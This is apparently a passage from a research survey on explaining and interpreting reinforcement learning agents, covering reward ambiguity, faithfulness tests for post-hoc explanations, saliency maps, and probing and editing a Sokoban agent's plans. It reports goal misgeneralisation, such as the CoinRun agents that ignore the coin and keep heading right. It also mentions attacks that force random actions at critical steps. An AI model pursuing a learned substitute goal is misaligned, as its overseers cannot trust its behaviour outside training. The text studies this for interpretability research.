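Even for an agent that acts optimally, the goal is not unique. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing the best policies. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), with 0 for any state that ends the task, and replaces the reward R with

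R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the grid world, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the exit. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0.45 |
| Each later action before the last | 0 | −0.05 |
| Reaching the exit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value at the start | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Under the original reward, the key is only a means to reach the exit. Under the shaped reward, the agent gets almost as much reward for the key as for the exit, then loses a little for every step it carries the key. Both rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour, and would still do so if we moved the key or the door. So an optimal agent's behaviour alone cannot fully settle whether a subgoal is valuable in itself.

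The full set of Q-values can distinguish these two rewards. Just after the agent picks up the key, the best action is worth 0.48 under the original reward and −0.02 under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues proved that a complete Q-function determines the expected reward of every action in every state, which an optimal policy does not. But this requires exact Q-values, and the errors in a deep network's estimates could easily hide such differences.

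### Competence and varied environments

Assuming that an agent is competent narrows the possible explanations of its behaviour, sometimes enough to predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent maximises a known measure of success and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. They then ask what it would do in a new environment.

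Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the body works can fit all the earlier data equally well but recommend opposite treatments for these patients, and the AI could have learned either. Before anyone observes the AI, the difference in expected benefit that it assigns to the two treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. The observations narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but because that range includes both positive and negative values, they don't show which treatment the AI would choose. In other cases the same calculation does rule out an action, which is a useful guarantee if that action is the dangerous one.

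More varied observations can narrow the range further. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same types of square in different layouts. Feedback from the first grid identifies a reward that works in both, but feedback from the second leaves several possibilities, some of which fail in the first. The choice of environments also matters because demonstrations are hard to obtain. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then pick those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations they needed.

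These methods still assume something about how the demonstrator plans. Without that assumption, the reversed goal paired with the reversed planner still fits the behaviour, however many environments we try. Skalse and colleagues add that a reward learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another if actions have different effects there. This result holds only if the reward can depend on the state an action leads to.

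*General agents contain world models* shows how much we can learn from a policy when the goal is known. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that receive a goal as an input and succeed at many goals with several steps. Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two goals and records which one it pursues. The choice indicates which goal the agent is more likely to achieve. By repeating this with different goals, they recover the probabilities of what follows each action, and the estimates improve as the agent handles longer sequences of subgoals. So the policy of such an agent contains a usable model of its environment. The agent in the grid world has no goal input, so this method would not work on it.

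### Moving the coin

The best-known example of training behaviour not showing which goal an agent has learned comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. Every successful episode therefore fit the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" equally well.

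Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random places in new levels. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain the idea.

Moving the coin ruled out "reach the coin" but left other possibilities, such as "go right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

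They also examined the critic, the network that estimates values during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. In levels with a permeable wall, it gave the highest values to states just before the wall, but the agent did not stay there. An analyst who used the critic to explain the policy, even reading its values correctly, would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, when its behaviour pointed to going right. This can happen because the critic only helps to train the policy and does not choose the agent's actions.

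Another of their experiments bears directly on subtasks. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When they reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. During training, "fetch a key in order to open a chest" would have seemed a perfect explanation. Fetching keys was a real subtask, but the need to open chests did not determine when the agent stopped fetching them.

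Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing how well two models explain the agent's path, one that assumes the agent pursues some goal and one that assumes only a fixed rule for acting. In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that had memorised a route. They had to specify the possible goals in advance, which they note is hard in larger environments. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires low reward in the new environment, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify how low.

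### How much variety is enough?

In CoinRun, agents were far more likely to go for the coin when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels with moved coins, even though it received no reward there.

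The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute required different behaviour. In two of the mazes, one where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in a corner and one with keys and chests, standard training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to produce the intended goal.

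They also proved that including a few levels that separate the two goals may not help. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1 and 1% of the levels separate the goals. A policy that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 of its average score. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at that policy. A high training score is therefore weak evidence about the policy's goal, even when some training levels could reveal it.

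Their solution is to train more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, so it sees more of them. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, this worked even when only 1% of levels were of this kind. The method depends on knowing the best possible score. With keys and chests, one version that estimated this score from the agent's own attempts did worse than standard training. Someone testing an explanation could similarly search for levels where two explanations predict different actions.

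An agent's training history can also help predict what it will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. They used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. These scores predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, although training had never required consistent preferences.

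Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. But an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes favoured colour. After training on a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow. The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when the two objects shared no feature, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore behave alike on the task they trained on last and still pursue different objects elsewhere.

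## How is faithfulness measured, and how have post-hoc methods scored?

Langosco and colleagues learned more about the CoinRun agent by moving the coin than they could have from any number of ordinary episodes. Researchers use weaker tests for most post-hoc explanations. The common tests are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Procedure | How a wrong explanation can still pass |
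|---|---|---|
| Agreement | compare predicted and actual actions in recorded states | its few errors fall on the decisions that matter, or in states nobody recorded |
| Return | let a surrogate policy act and add up its reward | a different policy earns the same reward |
| Changed steps | replace the actions at "critical" steps and see how much reward the agent loses | the steps matter, but not for the reason given |
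| Predicted response | change something the explanation makes a prediction about and watch the agent | a rival explanation predicts the same response |

### Agreement with the policy's actions

Agreement is the usual fidelity score. It is the fraction of the states s that a policy π visits in which the surrogate π̂ chooses the same action, so that π(s) = π̂(s).

A surrogate can agree with the policy on nearly every step and still rarely match it for a whole episode. If errors are independent, a surrogate with 99% agreement per step matches an entire 100-step episode with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If errors are not independent, the share of episodes matched can be anywhere from 0%, when every episode contains exactly one error, to 99%, when one episode in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest have no errors.

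After one error, a surrogate that is in control may also reach states that the policy never visits, where nobody has measured its agreement.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, constructed a corridor where, of two surrogates, the one that agrees more often with the best policy performs worse. The best policy walks left and, one square before the end, steps down to the main goal. A goal at the right-hand end is worth slightly less. The surrogate that always moves left disagrees with the best policy only at the step down to the goal, so it earns nothing. The surrogate that always moves right disagrees at nearly every step but earns almost the maximum.

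Neither surrogate explains the policy well. "Always left" omits the step that was the purpose of the rest of the walk, while "always right" describes a policy that goes to a different place. A surrogate's high return therefore cannot replace its agreement with the policy as a measure of fidelity.

Some researchers report agreement separately for important decisions. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained "influence predictors" alongside an agent, one for each source of reward. Their agent crossed a grid to a green square and had to avoid dangerous objects. For each source c, the predictor learns

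U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next action a′

Here r_c is the reward from that source and s′ is the next state. The absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of how strongly the danger affects a state. An explanation compares the predictors along two routes. For example, it might read "going down feels safer" if the other route passes near dangerous objects.

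To test faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues chose the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence and compared it with the agent's action. The two agreed 72% of the time. A classifier trained to predict the action from the influences reached 76%. In "critical" states, where at least one predictor exceeded 0.1, agreement was 83%. These states covered at least 20% of the environment. Agreement rose above 90% at higher thresholds. They conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions matter most.

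That conclusion is too strong, because the predictors determine which states count as critical. Their discount factor was 0.5, so a reward of 1 that is n actions away has an influence of 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. An accurate predictor would exceed 0.1 only within four actions of the goal or a danger, and 0.2 only within three. These may be the easiest decisions to predict, but the explanations are meant for choices such as which way to go around a wall, which an agent often makes much earlier. It would also help to know how often a trivial rule, such as always predicting the agent's most common action, agrees with the agent.

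In a second environment, a simplified version of Minecraft, the sum of the predictors' values typically differed from the agent's value estimates by about 3% over nine test runs on one map. The values match closely, but this error doesn't measure whether the actions match.

### The return of a surrogate policy

Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that a computer could check for safety, which is very hard with a deep network. Their algorithm, VIPER, copies the network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action:

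1. Let the network play in the first round and the latest tree in every later round, and record the states.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data in which each state has the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the state's value and the value of its worst action.
4. Train a new tree on this sample.
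5. After the last round, keep the best tree.

The first step matters because the trees' mistakes lead to new states, for which the network then supplies the right actions. The weights in the third step focus the tree's training on states where a bad action would lose a lot of reward.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
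| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three are perfect scores. DAgger, an earlier method without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong. These trees work well as policies but are less convincing as explanations of the networks, and Bastani and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence of this.

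In Atari Pong, the network takes images as input, whereas the tree receives the position and motion of the ball and paddle as numbers. The tree therefore can't show how the network finds the ball, or whether it relies on something else on the screen. In simplified Pong, the network and the tree both had perfect scores over the test games. A solver, which is a program that searches for any case that breaks a rule, then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so an engineer who read the tree as an explanation of the network would have wrongly warned users about this fault. The network may also have faults that the tree can't reveal.

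Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof is an advantage of the tree, but it applies only to the tree itself.

A tree with hundreds of nodes also isn't easy to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes tracing the rules behind an action, which is always possible with VIPER's trees, from working through the computation, which a person can't do when the trees are deep.

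VIPER also has trouble with harder tasks. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it favours reward over agreement, although an explanation should describe what the network does. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the surrogate's return:

η(π(a|s) − π̂(a|s))²

This is the squared difference between the probabilities that the network and the surrogate assign to an action, multiplied by a weight η. FIPE was tested on small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each method was trained ten times and played 20 episodes after each training run. Further tests replaced the decision tree with either a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the action from similar recorded states, or a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between states that call for different actions.

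| Surrogate | Agreement, three marines | Win rate, three marines | Agreement, eight marines | Win rate, eight marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 72% | 77% | 77% | 23% |
| VIPER, tree | 66% | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| FIPE, tree | 89% | 88% | 79% | 24% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbour | 92% | 94% | 77% | 64% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90% | 86% | 77% | 79% |

FIPE clearly improved agreement with three marines on each side. With eight, agreement hardly varied, but win rates ranged from under 1% to 79%. The surrogates must have made very different errors at about the same rate, so agreement alone would not distinguish a surrogate that plays well from one that almost always loses.

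None of these figures is high enough for a step-by-step explanation of a battle. If errors are independent, a surrogate with 77% agreement matches ten consecutive actions only about 7% of the time. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have to treat matching results as enough because they cannot observe the network's process.

### Changing the critical steps

Some methods pick out the moments that decided an episode's result rather than copying the policy. Saulières groups them by whether they select time steps, states or actions. The usual test of these methods is stronger than agreement because it changes what the agent does and measures the consequences.

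Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, start with recorded episodes and their final rewards. They train a model to predict the reward from the episode, and design its last layer so that each time step has a weight. Steps with large weights count as critical. The method never queries the policy. Their test has four steps:

1. Find the longest unbroken run among the K steps with the largest weights.
2. Replay the episode up to the start of that run.
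3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the game and compare the new reward with the old one.

The score is log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max), where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower scores are better. If 5 random actions in a 100-step episode turn a full win into a full loss, the score is log 0.05 − log 1, or about −3.0. If another method needs 20 steps to cause half that change, its score is log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about −0.9.

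Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with saliency, attention and other ways of weighting steps, and EDGE had the best scores in all three games they tested. They also used the weights to attack the agent, by forcing random actions at the 30 steps that were most often critical. In Pong, the attack lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points with EDGE's weights and by 30 with the best alternative. In the other two games, both with simulated human-like robots, EDGE's lead was only one or two points.

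*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network, the mask, that can replace the agent's action with a random one at any step. Training rewards the mask for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the agent's expected reward the same. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by giving the mask a small bonus for each action it replaces.

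In the same replay test, *StateMask* scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on value functions. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when it acted randomly at the 10% of steps each method ranked highest.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Better value-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 85 | 63 | 36 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 36 | 3 | 29 |
| Connect 4 | 35 | 33 | 26 |
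| DouDizhu (a card game) | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| StarCraft II | 83 | 70 | 77 |

The 3-point drop in win rate for EDGE in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker, is surprising because the attack in EDGE's own evaluation lowered it by 35 points. The two attacks were set up differently, and the agents may have differed too. Three researchers worked on both papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the gap. Such scores seem to depend heavily on the details of the attack.

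The test also favours *StateMask*, since the mask is trained to find where random actions do no harm and the test measures the harm that random actions do. That isn't a flaw if we want to know about this harm. However, other methods were designed for slightly different questions, and a lower score on this test doesn't mean that they do badly on those.

Comparisons with other methods also don't show how much better any of them is than picking steps at random. *RICE* includes this comparison in a different setting, where an agent resumes training from a mixture of ordinary starting states and critical states. This improved the agent more than starting from randomly chosen states it had visited. Other methods find critical steps by predicting the episode's reward. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two of them. AIRS estimates each state's contribution to the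 final reward of one episode, and the Deep State Identifier hides parts of an episode to see which states its predictions depend on.

A critical step need not have anything to do with a subgoal, which is the larger problem for an explanation by subtasks. Suppose the agent in the grid world goes for the key and has only the twelve actions it needs to reach the exit. Any wrong action makes it late, so all twelve steps are critical. If the same agent has plenty of time and rewards are not discounted, it can recover from any single random action, so no step is critical on its own. The policy is the same in both cases, and neither result singles out the key. Cheng and colleagues add that the mask may miss important states whose good and bad effects on the reward cancel out.

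### Testing saliency maps with changes to the game

A saliency map explains an agent's behavior only once someone interprets its bright areas, for example by concluding that the agent "is aiming at the gap in the wall". In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how researchers make such interpretations and whether they are correct.

A review of 90 papers found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 took the bright areas to show where the agent was attending, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. For one, this was more maps from repeated runs, and for the other two, it was experiments that changed the image. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

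Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers write each claim about a saliency map in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They tested such claims with Toybox, which provides versions of several Atari games whose state researchers can edit. Saliency maps usually come from blurring or covering pixels, which can produce images that the game could never show, whereas moving an object inside the game produces a normal image. They trained agents on two games and made three types of map, based on gradients, blurred regions and hidden objects.

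In Breakout, where a ball breaks a wall of bricks, a well-known explanation is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient if it moved left and more salient if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

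The second game was Amidar, in which the player fills in a board while avoiding enemies. On the maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. One explanation is that the agent uses the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died early. So the score did matter, as the maps had indicated. But the score's brightness followed nearly the same course under every change, even when the agent played badly, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

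The third claim was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, and it was based on nearby enemies seeming brighter than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, however, the correlation between brightness and distance was weak for all five enemies, and it was positive for some and negative for others. The brightness also hardly changed when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away.

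They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish an explanation without other evidence. The experiments support this, though they cover only two games and one type of agent. The Breakout test also measured only the saliency map, without tracking where the agent sent the ball. It shows that the map is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent could still aim at a tunnel the map doesn't highlight. Testing the explanation itself would require moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball.

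### Random weights and impossibility theorems

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic test on image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Simple gradient maps changed, as they should. But maps from guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it traces an output back to the pixels, hardly changed when the higher layers were randomized. These maps looked convincing mainly because they outlined the objects in the picture.

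Guo and colleagues used this test to choose which saliency methods to compare with EDGE. Passing it is a minimum requirement, because it shows that a map depends on the weights but not that anyone has interpreted the map correctly. The test is almost useless for subtask explanations based on behaviour. An agent with random weights no longer fetches the key, so any summary of its behaviour would change, whether or not the summary was correct.

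Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods have a more fundamental limit. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, such as its average output.
- Linearity means that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

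Two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties. The theorems also require that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks. Under these conditions, using the scores to infer how the output responds to small changes in an input may work no better than guessing.

For example, suppose a network's score for "up" depends only on the distance to the key, and the score is 0 at the baseline distance and 1 at the current distance. The attribution to distance must then be 1 to satisfy completeness. It is 1 whether the score is rising, flat or falling around the current distance, so it doesn't show whether moving the key slightly further away would make "up" more or less likely.

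This result concerns the worst case, and the scores may still be informative for a particular network if it is simple enough. The result also does not cover every saliency map. Gradients, for example, describe the effect of small changes directly and are not complete, so the problems in Breakout and Amidar are separate evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then evaluating the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs, which for an agent amounts to an intervention.

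### Why not use a readable policy instead?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for data whose features already have a clear meaning.

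VIPER supports this argument in part. If engineers use the tree to control the system, its fidelity to the network no longer matters, and they can prove properties of the policy that runs. A three-node tree was enough to balance a pole. But the tree had to learn from a trained network. A method that trained a tree policy without one reached a return of only about 104 out of 200 on the pole task, even after 200,000 practice runs. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, too many to read in practice. Rudin's advice is therefore most useful where a small model is good enough, which isn't true of many tasks that lead people to use deep reinforcement learning.

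The main defence of post-hoc tools is that an explanation doesn't have to be right to be useful, provided someone tests it before relying on it. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten practitioners who use such tools. One added a saliency map to a StarCraft II agent and saw that the agent focused on useless parts of the background. The developer suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm and found that the change worked. Another developer's self-driving car kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the car was treating roundabouts as intersections with missing traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts.

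In both cases the developers used the explanation as a starting point and could check it through the repair. In the same interviews, however, a practitioner who had distilled a game-playing policy into a decision tree found that the tree explained simple actions in obvious terms and gave clearly wrong explanations of sophisticated ones.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that explains an agent's action by working out how the action would change if the agent had not observed a particular object. Users can also edit the agent's past observations and see how its actions change. In a study with seven developers and seven users of their agents, the developers found 20.9% more faults and limitations than with a baseline method. The sample is small, but finding faults is a fairer test of a debugging tool than asking whether people like it.

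Critical steps have a similar use, although the gains are modest. When Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from the steps *StateMask* identified, win rates rose by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the four games in their main results. EDGE's repairs added 1.2 to 2.9 points.

### What would test a subtask explanation?

An explanation such as "the agent is fetching the key in order to open the door" implies both that the key guides the agent's movements and that the agent goes for it because the door is shut. Each of these claims predicts how the agent will respond to particular changes, so the format that Atrey and colleagues propose for saliency maps is easy to apply here too.

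Suppose the agent in the grid world now starts in the bottom right corner of the room and the key is in the bottom left. The door is still at the top of the right-hand wall. Three different agents would all go left first: one that fetches the key to open the door, one that collects every key it sees, and one that follows the wall on its left. The following changes would distinguish them.

| Change | Fetches the key for the door | Collects every key | Follows the wall |
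|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | left | left |
| Move the key to the top right corner | up | up | left |
| Put the key behind glass and a spare key in the top right corner | up | up | left |
| Give the agent a key at the start and leave the other where it is | up | left | left |
| Open the door at the start | up | left | left |

Moving or blocking a subgoal, such as a key, tests whether it guides the agent. Completing the subgoal, or removing the need for it, tests whether the agent pursues it for the purpose the explanation gives. An explanation could easily pass the first test and fail the second. In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, agents went out of their way for keys they could not use, which suggests that their goal was closer to collecting every key than to collecting only those they could use.

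The starting position matters as much as the change. If the agent started in the bottom left corner with the key in the top left, as it did originally, giving it a key in advance would prove little. Walking up the left wall and then along the top is also one of the shortest routes to the door, so all three agents could take the same path. The test designer has to look for situations where the rival explanations disagree, and should write down the predictions before running the agent. The score is then the share of correct predictions in only those situations. Adding ordinary episodes would raise the score for every explanation, including the wrong ones.

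A wrong prediction also needs careful interpretation, because an agent that has never seen a key in the top right corner may fail to recognise it there. Atrey and colleagues warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. One safeguard is to check that the agent still behaves competently after the change, meaning that it avoids obstacles and reaches places it could reach before. Another is to test the same claim with several different changes.

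Earlier experiments have carried out parts of this test. Rietz and colleagues completed a subgoal for their agent by marking the right-hand target as visited, and its best action changed. Moving the coin in CoinRun tested a goal in the same way. But these experiments examined particular agents and did not score a method that produces subtask explanations. Scores for such methods usually measure other things, such as how closely clips of one skill resemble each other or how well a summary matches a person's. A method could do well on these measures even if nobody had tested whether the agent would follow the key to another corner.

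## Do networks trained without a hierarchy compute with subgoals?

Moving the key to another corner shows whether an agent responds to the key, but not how its network produces the response. A flat policy might represent something like "fetch the key" in its activations, the numbers its layers compute between observation and action. It might instead produce the same behaviour through many small reactions, none of which corresponds to a subtask. To find out which, researchers try to read a subgoal from the activations and then change it.

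### Reading a concept and then changing it

A linear probe scores each possible answer by multiplying every activation by a weight specific to that answer and adding up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose we run the agent in the grid world many times, label each step with its subtask ("fetch the key", "open the door" or "walk to the exit"), and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe is always right on new episodes, the network seems to represent its subgoals.

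But the observation already includes whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, and these two facts determine the label. The wall-follower's network receives the same observation, so a probe of that network could be just as accurate. A second probe trained on the raw observation would also be right every time, which would reveal the problem. The first probe's accuracy suggests that the network has computed something only if it exceeds the second's.

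Even a large gap doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Many agents compute their actions and value estimates from the same layers, so the information may affect only the value estimate. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes a similar problem in language models, where information about a later event may be present because it helps predict the current word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes probes that read which animal a model will name in its next sentence, but considers planning unlikely in that case.

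The stronger test is to change the activations so that the probe's output changes, and then watch what the agent does. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains the difference with a network that predicts moves in a board game. Probes can recover the position of the pieces from the network's activations, so the activations contain that information. If researchers alter the encoded position but not the list of past moves, and the predicted moves fit the altered position, they have strong evidence that the network uses the encoded position.

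Any large disturbance can change behaviour, so these edits need a control, usually an edit of the same size in a random direction. For networks that simulate an environment, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also compares each edit with no edit and with an edit toward the wrong target, and requires that the edit leave unrelated information intact.

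Probes and edits can give very different results. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied language models that act in a grid world. Probes could decode the state of the grid, but replacing activations at a single layer didn't change the chosen action in any of 456 runs. The action also stayed the same in 144 control runs where it should have, but this means little because the edits never had any effect. One explanation is that the information is spread over many layers, so changing one isn't enough. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores the information, but the claim that the network uses it remains unsupported.

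### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Its network runs its three layers three times before each action, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has a memory that holds 32 numbers for each square of the board and carries over from tick to tick. The designers built in no subtasks and no model of what a move would do.

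Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts that label every square:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both labels depend on what the agent does later in the episode. The simplest probes read only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, and larger ones read a block of 3 by 3 squares. The baseline probes read the same squares of the raw board. The table gives F1 scores for the second layer. F1 combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Each figure is the average over the four directions and "never", so the many squares labelled "never" don't dominate it.

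| Concept | Memory, one square | Memory, 3 by 3 | Raw board, one square | Raw board, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a single square doesn't show where the walls and targets are. The gap still shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere on the board to that square, in a form a very simple probe can decode.

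When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, occasionally with an arrow missing. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a box's route changed from a short, blocked path to a longer one, or to a path leading to a different target.

Those examples were selected, but Bush and colleagues also measured the improvement across 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks, even though nothing on the board had moved. Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more levels when given extra time. This benefit appeared at about the same stage of training as the two concepts.

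### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each of two types, then reflected and rotated them to make 200 of each. In one type, the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes. In the other, it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option.

At every step, the intervention added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route. It also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had set off that way. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

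| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random probes did better than one might expect, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some random edits evidently disrupt the short route enough to send the agent the other way. This makes the result for box routes in the first layer the weakest of the six. The other gaps are large, and the directional edit covered only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded arrows also changed to the long route.

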